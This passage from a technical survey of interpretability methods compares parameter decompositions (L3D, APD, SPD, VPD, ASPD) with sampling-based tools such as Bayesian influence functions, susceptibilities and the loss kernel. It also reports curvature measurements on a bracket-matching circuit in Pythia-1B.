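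The method also has practical problems. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers have to guess how many components an input needs. In the task with 100 functions, inputs used one function on average. Allowing 1.28 components per input spread some functions over several components, while allowing only 1 made more components cover two functions.

### Decomposing gradients

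Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), which Chrisman and colleagues published in April 2025, depends on derivatives even more. It does not split the weights at all. It splits the gradients that individual inputs produce:

1. Take an input and measure the divergence between its output and a reference, which is the output on another randomly chosen input. A different output is necessary because the divergence from the network's own output has zero gradient.
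2. Compute the gradient of this divergence with respect to the parameters.
3. Express the gradient in terms of a learned set of low-rank directions, called subnetworks, and keep only the largest contributions.
4. Adjust the subnetworks so that these few contributions reconstruct the gradient as well as possible.

This resembles sparse dictionary learning but uses gradients instead of activations. On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D found five subnetworks, each encoding and decoding one feature. The reconstruction error was 19% of the size of the gradients. Chrisman and colleagues attribute this error to interference between features that are active together, and expect less of it in larger networks. A model that mixed ten features through five hidden units had an error of 6.4%.

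Apart from their ReLUs, these models are linear, so a gradient at the trained parameters stays informative far from them. Chrisman and colleagues therefore built a harder test, a network with four hidden layers that squares each of its five inputs. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but with an error of 32%. Part of the error was probably due to a setting that allowed only half a subnetwork per sample on average.

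They then moved the parameters along each subnetwork and measured the outputs. The output for the matching input changed most. Large moves also changed other outputs, but much less. This is evidence that local derivatives can be informative about larger changes, at least in a network this small.

Although the weights can be moved along one of L3D's subnetworks, it is not clear how much to subtract to remove it, because the subnetworks have length 1 and an arbitrary sign, and they don't add up to the weights. In the toy model of superposition, moving far enough along a subnetwork switched a feature off, but Chrisman and colleagues say this is less straightforward in networks with more complex losses. They also suspect that local derivatives work well because current networks have more parameters than they need, which a better training algorithm could change.

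L3D's results on real models were preliminary. With 100 subnetworks, the error was 40% for one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. Many of the subnetworks had a recognisable role, such as completing "thank you".

### Removing parts and measuring

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaces the attributions with actual removals. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. For every subcomponent, a small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

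m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays in place, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and absent. Training compares the output of the changed network with the original output, and a penalty on g pushes the importances down. A subcomponent can therefore only keep a low importance if the network tolerates its removal, along with the random removal of others.

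In the network a + b − ab, suppose both weights have importance 0. With random multipliers m_a and m_b, the squared error is ((1 − m_a)(1 − m_b))², which averages 1/9. The quadratic approximation at the trained weights predicts zero error. Raising the importance of a to 1 removes the error for any value of m_b.

SPD still trains by gradient descent, but it takes the derivatives at the changed parameters, where any damage from the change shows up. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* makes the same distinction when it compares the method with singular learning theory. A direction must be removable all the way to zero, not just degenerate near the trained parameters.

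On the toy model of superposition, SPD matched the directions of the five columns to three decimal places and their lengths to within 1%. It also succeeded on a version with an extra 2 × 2 identity matrix in the middle, where APD failed. SPD used five subcomponents for the encoding matrix and two for the identity.

### A whole language model

Random removals can miss rare but harmful combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on random removals could do worse than random guessing when the removals were chosen to cause the most damage. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore trains on both random removals and worst cases, which it searches for by using gradient ascent to find values of r that maximise the error.

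VPD has five losses. Two measure the error under random and worst-case removals, one penalises importance, and one keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The fifth makes up for a weakness of rank as a measure of simplicity. The toy-price weights (2, 3) form a single row, which has rank 1 whether or not it is split. If the data are two red bricks and two green balls, the whole row is used four times, while (2, 0) and (0, 3) are used twice each. The total is four either way, so there is no reason to split. The fifth loss is a penalty proportional to u × log₂(1 + u) for a subcomponent used u times. This gives 9.3 for the whole row and a total of 6.3 for the two parts, which favours splitting.

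Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert words to vectors and back. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicted the next word with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would produce an equally good model.

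| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is similar to the result for the 16-million-direction dictionary on GPT-4, but the GPT-4 test replaced the activations of a single layer, while VPD replaced the attention and feedforward matrices in all four layers of its model. The comparison is only rough because the two models are so different.

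Worst-case removals were much more damaging. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust but argue that complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose that 100 unused parts each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing them all changes nothing, but removing only the downward ones shifts the output by 0.5. The researchers limit this problem by searching for removals that apply to every text in a batch, which favors systematic faults over accidents of a single text. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

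One example shows why the choice of removals matters. After an opening angle bracket and some symbols, the model gave a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention subcomponents in the second layer reduced this to 0.015. But when Bushnaq and colleagues ran only the subcomponents they had identified as relevant, the same removal left the probability at about 1. With worst-case removals of the remaining subcomponents, it fell to 0.021, much closer to the original model's 0.015.

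Bushnaq and colleagues still used gradients to trace how subcomponents influence one another. They acknowledge that gradients can underestimate effects that pass through a saturated attention head, as happened in APD.

### Compute and non-unique answers

The methods differ in how much they infer from derivatives and how much they measure:

| Method | How it decides what an input needs | What training measures |
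|---|---|---|
| L3D | gradients at the trained weights | how well a few subnetworks reconstruct the gradients |
| APD | gradients at the trained weights | output with only the selected components |
| SPD | learned prediction | output after random removals |
| VPD | learned prediction | output after random and worst-case removals |

Derivatives take little compute because a single set of gradients gives estimates for all components at once. By contrast, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations of 100 components to remove, even without partial removals. SPD tests only one random combination per training step, but VPD also runs three steps of a search for harmful combinations.

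Predicting the importances also takes a lot of compute. VPD uses an eight-layer transformer whose stated dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. Rank-one subcomponents use much less memory than APD's full-sized components, but they add the step of working out which subcomponents belong together.

Measuring the effect of a removal does not guarantee a unique answer. In the network a + b − ab, either a or b can have an importance of 1 with the same result. APD and SPD also gave different answers for the larger network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD divided the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, and so treated the matrix as a single component of rank 50. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that APD's answer was wrong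 because of a badly chosen limit on the number of components.

SPD could also produce about 100 parts if the penalty on importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this mostly went away when they kept the multipliers from going negative, which supports the single-component interpretation. Even then, the 50 subcomponents have no preferred directions, since many other sets of 50 rank-one matrices have the same sum. In networks with two or three layers, SPD's results also depended on the random starting point.

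The number of parts seems more stable in VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, and VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. Splitting a mechanism into many specialised copies does not help, because copies that an input does not need may stay on and distort the output for that input.

The definition of a simple component is also ambiguous. Braun and colleagues point out that the same computation can have a higher rank if a network spreads it over several layers. They speculate that a version of the local learning coefficient might measure simplicity regardless of how the computation is spread across layers.

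In September 2026, Cao and colleagues proposed using activations to narrow the choice. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns activation features and weight components together, with each feature switching one component on or off. It trains the active components to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, so the training signal does not have to pass through the rest of the network. This let them decompose one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters.

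In a test on one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a language model tried to pick the odd one out of five texts, four of which activated the same component. It succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD's components and 20% of the time for VPD's, the rate expected from guessing. Adding the local training signal to VPD made its components more interpretable, but still less so than ASPD's.

Cao and colleagues also tried adding VPD's removal losses to ASPD, but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. ASPD's components are therefore easier to recognise and to find in large models, but training does not ensure that one can remove the inactive ones in any combination.

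## Replacing the Hessian with samples of nearby parameters

Parameter decomposition removes parts of a network to test which are necessary. Other methods make small random changes to many weights at once and record which losses change together. As in estimates of λ, researchers usually use SGLD to sample low-loss parameters near the trained ones. They calculate the actual loss at each sample, so terms of all orders in the loss's Taylor expansion contribute, even where the Hessian is zero.

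Influence functions allow the most direct comparison between sampling nearby parameters and using the Hessian. They estimate how a network's loss on one example would change if another example were given more weight in training.

### Classical influence functions

Suppose training minimises the sum of the losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ on n examples. If example i gains a little weight, the minimum moves, and the loss on example j changes at the rate

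−gⱼᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ,

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two losses at the trained parameters and H is the Hessian of the summed loss. The extra weight pushes the parameters along −gᵢ. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns this push into a movement, which is larger where the curvature is smaller, and gⱼ converts the movement into a change in loss. A negative result means that more weight on example i would lower the loss on example j.

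The Hessian has no inverse at a degenerate minimum. For instance, two examples with losses w⁴ + w and w⁴ − w have an average loss of w⁴, which has its minimum and a zero second derivative at w = 0. The two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 there. If the weight of the first example rises from 1 to 1 + h, the minimum moves to about −(h/8)^(1/3), so increasing the weight by 0.001 moves the minimum by about 0.05. The rate of change at h = 0 is infinite, so no finite value for the example's influence would be correct.

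The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant γ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. In this example, the influence becomes 1/γ, so it depends entirely on the constant.

### Covariance in place of an inverse

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the single minimum with a distribution over parameters. They ask how the average loss on example j changes when example i gains weight. If the density is proportional to exp(−(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)), the answer is

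−Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ).

Raising the weight of example i by h multiplies the density by exp(−hℓᵢ), which makes parameter settings with a high ℓᵢ less probable. If ℓⱼ is usually high at the same settings, its average falls. Estimating the covariance of the two losses only requires calculating both at each sampled setting.

For the two quartic losses, let the density be proportional to exp(−τw⁴), where τ has the role of nβ. The variance of w is then about 0.34/√τ. Since the density is symmetric, w and w⁴ are uncorrelated, and

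−Cov(w⁴ + w, w⁴ − w) = Var(w) − Var(w⁴) ≈ 0.34/√τ − 1/(4τ²).

At τ = 100 this is 0.034. The sign is right, since more weight on the first example should raise the loss on the second.

The two methods nearly agree when the losses are quadratic. If w² replaces w⁴ in both examples and in the density, the variance of w becomes 1/(2τ). This is the inverse of the second derivative of τw², so the classical formula gives the same value. The covariance gives 1/(2τ) − 1/(2τ²). At τ = 100, the results are 0.005 and 0.00495.

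The same argument works with many parameters. A quadratic total loss gives the parameters a Gaussian distribution with covariance H⁻¹, so the linear parts of two losses have covariance gᵢᵀH⁻¹gⱼ, as in the classical formula. The curvature of the individual losses, Hᵢ and Hⱼ, adds ½ tr(HⱼH⁻¹HᵢH⁻¹), which becomes negligible as the number of examples grows.

For neural networks, Kreer and colleagues add the usual pull, of strength γ, towards the trained parameters. If the loss is quadratic, this has the same effect as damping. For the quartic losses with τ = 100 and γ = 1, the damped formula gives 1 but sampling gives about 0.033, because the quartic term keeps w much closer to zero than the pull would alone.

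### Tests by retraining

Kreer and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They retrained it 100 times on random subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on 10,000 test images. They compared three other methods:

- EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian with a refined version of K-FAC.
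- TRAK compares compressed gradients after a simpler correction for curvature.
- GradSim multiplies the two gradients together and ignores curvature.

Sampling did about as well as EK-FAC, and both consistently did better than TRAK and GradSim. Sampling was slightly ahead on smaller sets of training examples and EK-FAC on larger ones. Sampling's advantage on small sets may come from higher-order terms, but Kreer and colleagues say that errors in EK-FAC's approximation could also explain it. The scores varied substantially between repetitions with different random seeds, so either the test is unreliable or influence functions miss much of the effect of retraining.

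Sampling did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. The correlation was 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim, which ignores curvature altogether. Sampling reached only 0.110, even with the best settings found in a wide search. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to poorly understood sampler settings and expect to close it.

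Which method is faster depends on the size of the model. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier, but sampling was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models tested, with 400 training passages and 18 queries. EK-FAC's approximation has to be fitted first, and it took up 41 gibibytes of storage for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With a large number of queries, the fitting would add less time per query.

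Retraining the larger models would have been too expensive, so this comparison covers speed but not accuracy. For one response that Kreer and colleagues examined in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, neither method ranked recognisably relevant passages at the top. Comparing single words gave clearer results. For example, the losses on "She" and "elle" rose and fell together, as did those on "3" and "three".

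### Learning coefficients for one component

The learning coefficient λ is a single number for the whole network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) calculate it for parts of a network. They sample only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and hold the rest fixed. They can also measure the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code, to see how tightly that kind of data constrains the component.

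They studied a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feedforward layers. Some of its heads were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", an induction head helps predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. Others were multigram heads, which memorise common sequences, sometimes with gaps.

Wang and colleagues tracked each head's coefficient throughout training and grouped the curves by similarity. The groups matched the types of head they had identified from behaviour. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients performed tasks that can be described briefly, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with higher coefficients had memorised more sequences.

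The two induction heads ended training with nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Ablating that head did the most damage to repeated patterns of punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had partly specialised in code.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method with the loss measured against the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can only represent simpler sequences. Midway through training, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall. The researchers suspected that these heads were shifting from simple sequences to supporting heads in the second layer. They confirmed such a connection for nested brackets by intervening on the activations.

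Wang and colleagues also tried to track training with the Hessian. Its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, revealed some of the same stages and partly separated the same heads, but it was noisier and missed one stage boundary. The estimated rank did not show the stages, but it included only eigenvalues above 500, or above 7% of the largest, and so left out most of the constraints a rank should count. The comparison supports using sampling in practice, but it does not establish that higher-order terms explain why sampling did better.

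Holding the rest of the network fixed can also make components that back each other up, such as two heads, each appear unconstrained. In the network a + b − ab at a = b = 1, each weight has a coefficient of zero when the other is fixed, but sampling both together gives λ = 1/2.

### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, connect components to data by asking how a component would respond to a slightly different training set. Suppose that a fraction h of the data comes from a new source, such as legal text. For a component C, let φ_C be the rise in the original loss when only C's weights move. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes with h, divided by nβ:

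χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩/dh = −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L).

Here L is the loss on the original data and L′ is the loss on the new source. The covariance predicts the response without retraining, as influence functions do. Replacing the new source with a single token (a word or piece of a word) in its context gives a separate value for each token and each head. The Bayesian influence function is the special case in which φ is the loss on another example instead of the loss of a component.

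After each head's average is subtracted, a token's value is negative if changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make that token less probable. In that case, the head probably helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head works against predicting it.

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a 3-million-parameter transformer of the kind Wang and colleagues had studied. For each layer they made a table with one row per token and one column per head, then used PCA to find the main patterns. The largest pattern explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It affected all heads alike and mainly separated the starts of words from their endings.

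The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads in the known induction circuit from all the others. It did so in all four networks they trained from different random seeds. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can recover a real circuit, though anyone who kept only the largest pattern would have missed it.

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues extended the method to Pythia-14M. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens from 13 sources, linked each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities, and found 510 groups with few links to the rest. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different groups from asterisks used for formatting, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign were in the same group. In most of 30 randomly sampled groups, a single theme described more than 90% of the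 tokens.

About half of the groups, 259, matched a feature that sparse dictionary learning had found in the larger Pythia-70M. The groups also remained recognisable when Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens' susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But new searches in the larger models found fewer groups, between 241 and 358. Sampling is harder in larger models, and these models may also respond to more patterns at once, which would make the groups harder to separate.

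### The loss kernel

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) sample all the weights together and calculate the covariance between the losses on every pair of inputs. This covariance is the Bayesian influence function without its minus sign, but they use it to map how a network treats its data as a whole.

They first trained a two-layer transformer to add and divide modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. The kernel separated 10,000 inputs into additions and divisions, plus a small group of divisions in which the first number was zero. Covariances between the two tasks were close to zero.

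Their theory predicts this if the tasks use separate sets of weights. The total loss is then a sum of two terms that share no weights, so the density is a product and the two sets of weights vary independently. But zero covariance does not prove that the weights are separate. For the losses w⁴ + w and w⁴ − w, the covariance is zero at τ ≈ 0.82, although both depend on the same weight. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the transformer well enough to say whether its two mechanisms are separate.

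They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Images with strongly correlated losses often had related labels in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. On a map of 10,000 images, animals were largely separate from objects, with smaller regions for groups such as dogs, birds and musical instruments.

The variance of the loss on a single image also helped identify mislabelled images. In a version trained with 1,000 wrong labels, the average variance was 2.14 for mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others. A random mislabelled image had a higher variance than a random correctly labelled one about 96% of the time. Adam and colleagues suggest that the network has to memorise mislabelled images, which takes more precise weights.

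### Groups of components and data

None of these methods produces a functional basis. They group or rank components and inputs that researchers have already chosen:

| Method | Weights that vary | What researchers measure | What they group or rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian influence function | all, or a chosen subset | covariance of losses on two examples | training examples |
| Refined learning coefficient | one component | average rise in loss on chosen data | components |
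| Susceptibility | one component at a time | covariance of a component's loss with the loss on new data | components and tokens |
| Loss kernel | all | covariance of losses on every pair of inputs | inputs |

Baker and colleagues' patterns come closest to a basis, but each pattern combines whole attention heads, so it cannot separate two mechanisms within the same head. PCA also returns at most eight patterns for a layer with eight heads.

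The groups of tokens have a similar limit, because Gordon and colleagues put each token in at most one group, but a network may use several mechanisms to predict the same token. In their theory, a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of responses to many patterns in the data. They suggest that dictionary learning on the susceptibilities might separate these patterns in larger models.

The loss kernel could in principle test a proposed basis, since the losses on inputs that use separate mechanisms should have zero covariance. But the pull towards the trained weights can make these losses covary. Suppose one mechanism depends on u = w₁ and has loss ½u², while another depends on v = w₁ + w₂ and has loss ½v². Without the pull, u and v vary independently. The pull acts on w₁ and w₂ directly, which makes u and v correlated. If the pull is as strong as the loss, the correlation between the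 two losses is 1/6.

Independent mechanisms whose directions overlap in parameter space can therefore appear connected. Adam and colleagues note that real networks probably do not keep mechanisms in separate weights, and that the losses may separate only after a change of coordinates. They hope a version of the kernel for unlimited data would not depend on coordinates, but they have not defined one.

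### Dependence on sampler settings

The inverse temperature τ can change the sign of an influence. For two examples with losses w⁴ + w and w⁴ − w, more weight on the first raises the average loss on the second at τ = 100, so the influence is 0.034. At τ = 0.5, the samples spread further from zero and the shared w⁴ term dominates, so more weight on the first lowers the average loss on the second and the influence is −0.52.

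Kreer and colleagues may have seen the same effect in Inception-v1. For a picture of a lemon, sampling indicated that pictures of oranges helped, while EK-FAC indicated that they hurt. The researchers suggest that both results could be right, because pictures of oranges may help the network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

The strength of the pull, γ, also affects the loss kernel. Adam and colleagues found that images with correlated losses tended to share colours when the pull was weak and a category when it was stronger. The kernel changed little once γ was above roughly 900 to 1,500. This stability is reassuring, but it does not mean that categories describe the network more accurately than colours do.

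Sampling can also produce structure that the network never learned. Adam and colleagues recovered image labels perfectly from an untrained network after ten steps of SGLD. This happened because noise in the final layer raised or lowered the losses of all images with the same label together. Adam and colleagues therefore removed links between images with the same label when they drew their maps.

A strong pull may also remove much of sampling's advantage over the Hessian. In the retraining test on CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues used nβ = 200 and γ = 10,000. At these values, the pull restricts movement more than the loss does in any direction with curvature below 50. In the Pythia-14M test, this threshold was 62.5.

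Along a direction with zero curvature, the pull of 10,000 keeps a weight within about 0.01 of its trained value. At that distance, a loss of w⁴ would contribute only 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the exponent of the density, compared with 0.5 from the pull. The samples along any one such direction therefore mostly reflect the pull, and the method behaves much like a damped influence function. Sampling and EK-FAC score similarly on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with this. Small movements in many directions could still add up to a noticeable higher-order effect.

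How much tuning matters seems to depend on the model. On CIFAR-10, the scores were stable across a wide range of settings as long as the sampled losses had leveled off, but on Pythia-14M they were sensitive to the settings. Baker and colleagues describe the effect of SGLD's settings on susceptibilities as poorly understood. Ji and colleagues found that samplers can leave the region where a language model's predictions stay the same.

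Shirodkar offers the growth rate of the Fisher matrix as an alternative that needs no sampling. This method requires researchers to identify the relevant direction and align it across layers. When the solution set is too complicated for them to do this, sampling can still give an overall λ.

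## How far curvature goes in trained language models

Whether sampling adds information beyond the Hessian depends on how soon the loss departs from its quadratic approximation. Ji and colleagues measured this in Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, at all 154 released training checkpoints. They also compared the geometry with the effects of ablation, which required a task whose mechanism they could identify separately.

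### A bracket task with a known circuit

The task is to continue a string of nested brackets of four types. Whenever the next symbol is a closing bracket, it must match the most recent bracket still open. At 5,475 such positions, the finished model ranked the correct bracket first 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal continuations too. Counting only the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

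Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads and 16 feedforward layers. Ji and colleagues ablated and restored these 144 components, traced their outputs, and assigned 26 of them to a circuit that reads the brackets, tracks which are open, retrieves the type needed and writes the answer. Removing the activation directions that recorded the open brackets reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58% and 63%. The researchers used no geometric measurements to find the circuit, so any agreement between the circuit and such measurements is informative.

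### Separating the quadratic and quartic parts

For each component, the loss K was the average divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to the model's predictions after a change to that component's weights. The Hessian of K at the checkpoint is the component's Fisher matrix.

Ji and colleagues added random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of r times the typical weight in the same matrix. At r = 0.025, for example, a weight moves by about 2.5% of the typical size. They tried each change with both signs, which cancels the odd-order terms, so the average loss is

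c₂r² + c₄r⁴ + terms of sixth and higher order in r.

The coefficient c₂ is half the trace of the Fisher matrix. Halving r divides the quadratic term, c₂r², by 4 and the quartic term, c₄r⁴, by 16. Subtracting four times the average loss at r/2 from the average loss at r therefore removes the quadratic term and leaves ¾c₄r⁴.

They split the estimates of the learning coefficient in a similar way. At inverse temperature τ, they weighted each random change by exp(−τK) and multiplied the weighted average of K by τ. They then repeated the calculation on the same changes, with K replaced by its quadratic approximation. The difference between the two results is the contribution of higher-order terms, which is about τc₄r⁴ for small r.

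### The accuracy of the quadratic approximation

The researchers treated predictions as preserved if the divergence stayed below 0.02, the cross-entropy changed by at most 0.1 and accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. They tested the 26 circuit components and 7 others at every checkpoint, with 256 random changes at each size:

| Size of change (r) | Cases where every change preserved predictions | Median error of the quadratic approximation |
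|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | almost 100% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 9.8% |

So the quadratic approximation is very accurate for small random changes, though the error varies around the medians. In the finished model at r = 0.1, the measured coefficients imply an error of about 0.6% for one of the circuit's heads and about 2% for the feedforward layer in the second block. At step 2,000, early in training, the implied error for that layer is about 13%.

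The random changes also barely test the direction that ablation takes. The output matrix of one head in Pythia-1B has 524,288 weights. In units of the typical weight's size, setting them all to zero is a step of √524,288, or about 724 units, in a single direction. A random change with r = 0.025 moves the same weights by about 18 units in total, but this movement is spread over all directions, so typically only 0.025 units of it lie along the ablation direction.

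### Curvature in the direction of an ablation

Ji and colleagues have more direct evidence about ablation. They multiplied a component's output by 1 + g and measured the second derivative of the loss at g = 0, where g = −1 would be a full ablation. During training, this curvature rose and fell with the actual effect of ablating the component, with a median rank correlation of 0.98 after controlling for the Fisher trace, the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For the circuit components, the correlation was 0.87.

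This is good evidence that curvature can be informative about a large step if measured in the right direction. But a rank correlation doesn't show whether the approximation predicts the size of the effect correctly. The ranks would be the same if it always predicted four times the true effect, as it did for some of the two-weight networks.

The Fisher trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions, was less informative. Its changes from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's ablation effect. Replacing each component's ablation effect with the median effect across the whole model lowered the correlation only to 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that the components share. Controlling for the curvature along g removed almost all of the trace's association with ablation.

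This is a mixed result for someone looking for unknown mechanisms. The curvature along g follows ablation closely, but measuring it requires choosing a component first. The trace covers all directions within a component but reveals little about that component's particular role.

The agreement was also weaker on ordinary text. At the final checkpoint, rankings of the 144 components by estimated learning coefficient and by ablation had a correlation of 0.64 on the synthetic strings. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16 overall and slightly negative among attention heads alone. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, and the researchers had identified the circuit using only synthetic strings. Removing the activation directions that record the open brackets still lowered accuracy on the natural brackets from 83.6% to 58.2%, so the model seems to use at least part of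 the same mechanism for natural text.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of coordinates. When Ji and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every weight, instead of scaling the noise to the weights in each matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56.

### A spectrum without a gap

At a large inverse temperature τ, the quadratic estimate approximately counts the directions whose curvature is above 1/(τr²). Ji and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues for every component at every checkpoint and found that this count did not level off as τr² grew, as it would if some directions were constrained and the rest exactly free. Raising τr² from 10⁴ to 10⁵, and again to 10⁶, multiplied the count by about 4 each time. The next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4. The spectrum has no gap, so the number of constraints depends on the curvature threshold chosen.

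Higher-order terms hardly affected the count. At τr² = 10⁴, the median quartic correction was 0.032% of the estimate, and the correction was below 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. However, the researchers measured it at r = 0.0125, and for a fixed τr² the correction is proportional to r². At r = 0.1, the median would be about 2%.

The small correction does not rule out higher-order directions either. For a typical head in the finished model, the estimate of λ at this setting is roughly 140. A purely quartic direction adds at most 1/4 to that, less than 0.2%, so a handful of them could easily go unnoticed. They would still matter if an important part of the computation depended on them.

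Measuring one component at a time adds another ambiguity, because a component can have a higher-order direction even when the whole network has none. Ji and colleagues give the example of the loss (y + x²)², where the minima form a smooth curve and λ = 1/2. If y belongs to another component and is held at zero, the loss becomes x⁴ and λ falls to 1/4.

The count does not measure importance. Suppose a model's output is normally distributed with mean sθ and variance 1, and θ is currently 1. One parameter is constrained, so λ is 1/2 for any positive s, but setting θ to zero produces a divergence of s²/2. Changes in the count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in ablation effects for circuit components, compared with 0.47 for other components. Ji and colleagues think something similar explains the weak correlation for circuit components. As a circuit component becomes more important,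 its effect may grow mainly along directions that are already constrained.

### Samplers that leave the region

Ji and colleagues checked 48 chains of the usual sampler, SGLD, at each setting, and every chain left the region where predictions were preserved. With the standard settings of a widely used software library, which include a pull of γ = 100 towards the trained weights, the weights typically ended about three times their own size away from where they started. In a larger sweep with a weaker pull, they moved almost five times their size.

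In the weak-pull sweep, sampling all the weights of the finished model together raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 expected from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their size required a pull strength γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the loss gradient was negligible and the samples reflected little except the pull.

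The estimates from these distant samples tracked the quartic coefficient c₄ over training, with a correlation of 0.50, but not the Fisher trace or the curvature along g. Ji and colleagues conclude that such a sampler does detect something beyond curvature, but mostly a trend shared across the model. The chains had only 160 to 210 steps, so longer runs or smaller models might behave differently. Still, the result shows the risk of attributing an SGLD estimate to the geometry near the trained weights without checking how far the samples have moved.

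### Heads that back each other up

The eight heads in the first layer are a real example of components that can replace one another. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the correct closing bracket's logit relative to an incorrect one's by 2.80. (Logits are the scores that the model converts to probabilities.) The effects of ablating the heads one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the summed effects of single ablations (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of joint ablation (0.03).

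A joint effect can be larger than the sum of the single effects without involving higher-order terms. If the loss is (u + v)² and both parameters start at 0, increasing either one by 1 raises the loss by 1, while increasing both by 1 raises it by 4. The Hessian predicts this correctly because it includes the uv term.

To isolate what the Hessian misses, Ji and colleagues compared the model with a simplified version whose logits are linear in the scaling of two components. Both versions have the same Fisher matrix for these scalings, so any difference between them must come from higher-order terms. They then made small changes to both components, measured how much changing one altered the network's response to the other, and tested whether this measurement predicted the extra effect of ablating both.

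The median correlation over training was between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 pairs in the circuit, on three new sets of strings, and about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The higher-order terms therefore contain some information about joint ablations, but not much, at least when measured near the trained weights. Because 28 of the circuit pairs were among the first-layer heads, the result covers few separate mechanisms.

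The researchers constructed another example in which the missing interaction can be as large as one likes. Two components have scalings that change by a and b, and the loss is

log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab).

The Hessian at a = b = 0 is the identity matrix for every κ, so the quadratic approximation predicts that removing both components (a = b = −1) raises the loss by 1. The actual increase is 1.30 if κ is 1 and 3.18 if κ is 3. No eigenvalue is zero, and the learning coefficient λ is 1 in both cases, so neither the Hessian nor λ would distinguish the two cases.

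### Predicting the course of training

Training moves the weights in different directions than random perturbation or ablation does. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested the quadratic approximation along the training path of a 150-million-parameter language model. At ten points during training, they replaced the loss with this approximation, continued for another 10% of the training budget, and evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss.

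The table shows how long the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. The ranges cover three batch sizes, and no result could exceed 10% of training.

| Starting point in training | Further training predicted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0–0.3% |
| 50% | 0–1.9% |
| 70% | 1.0–4.8% |
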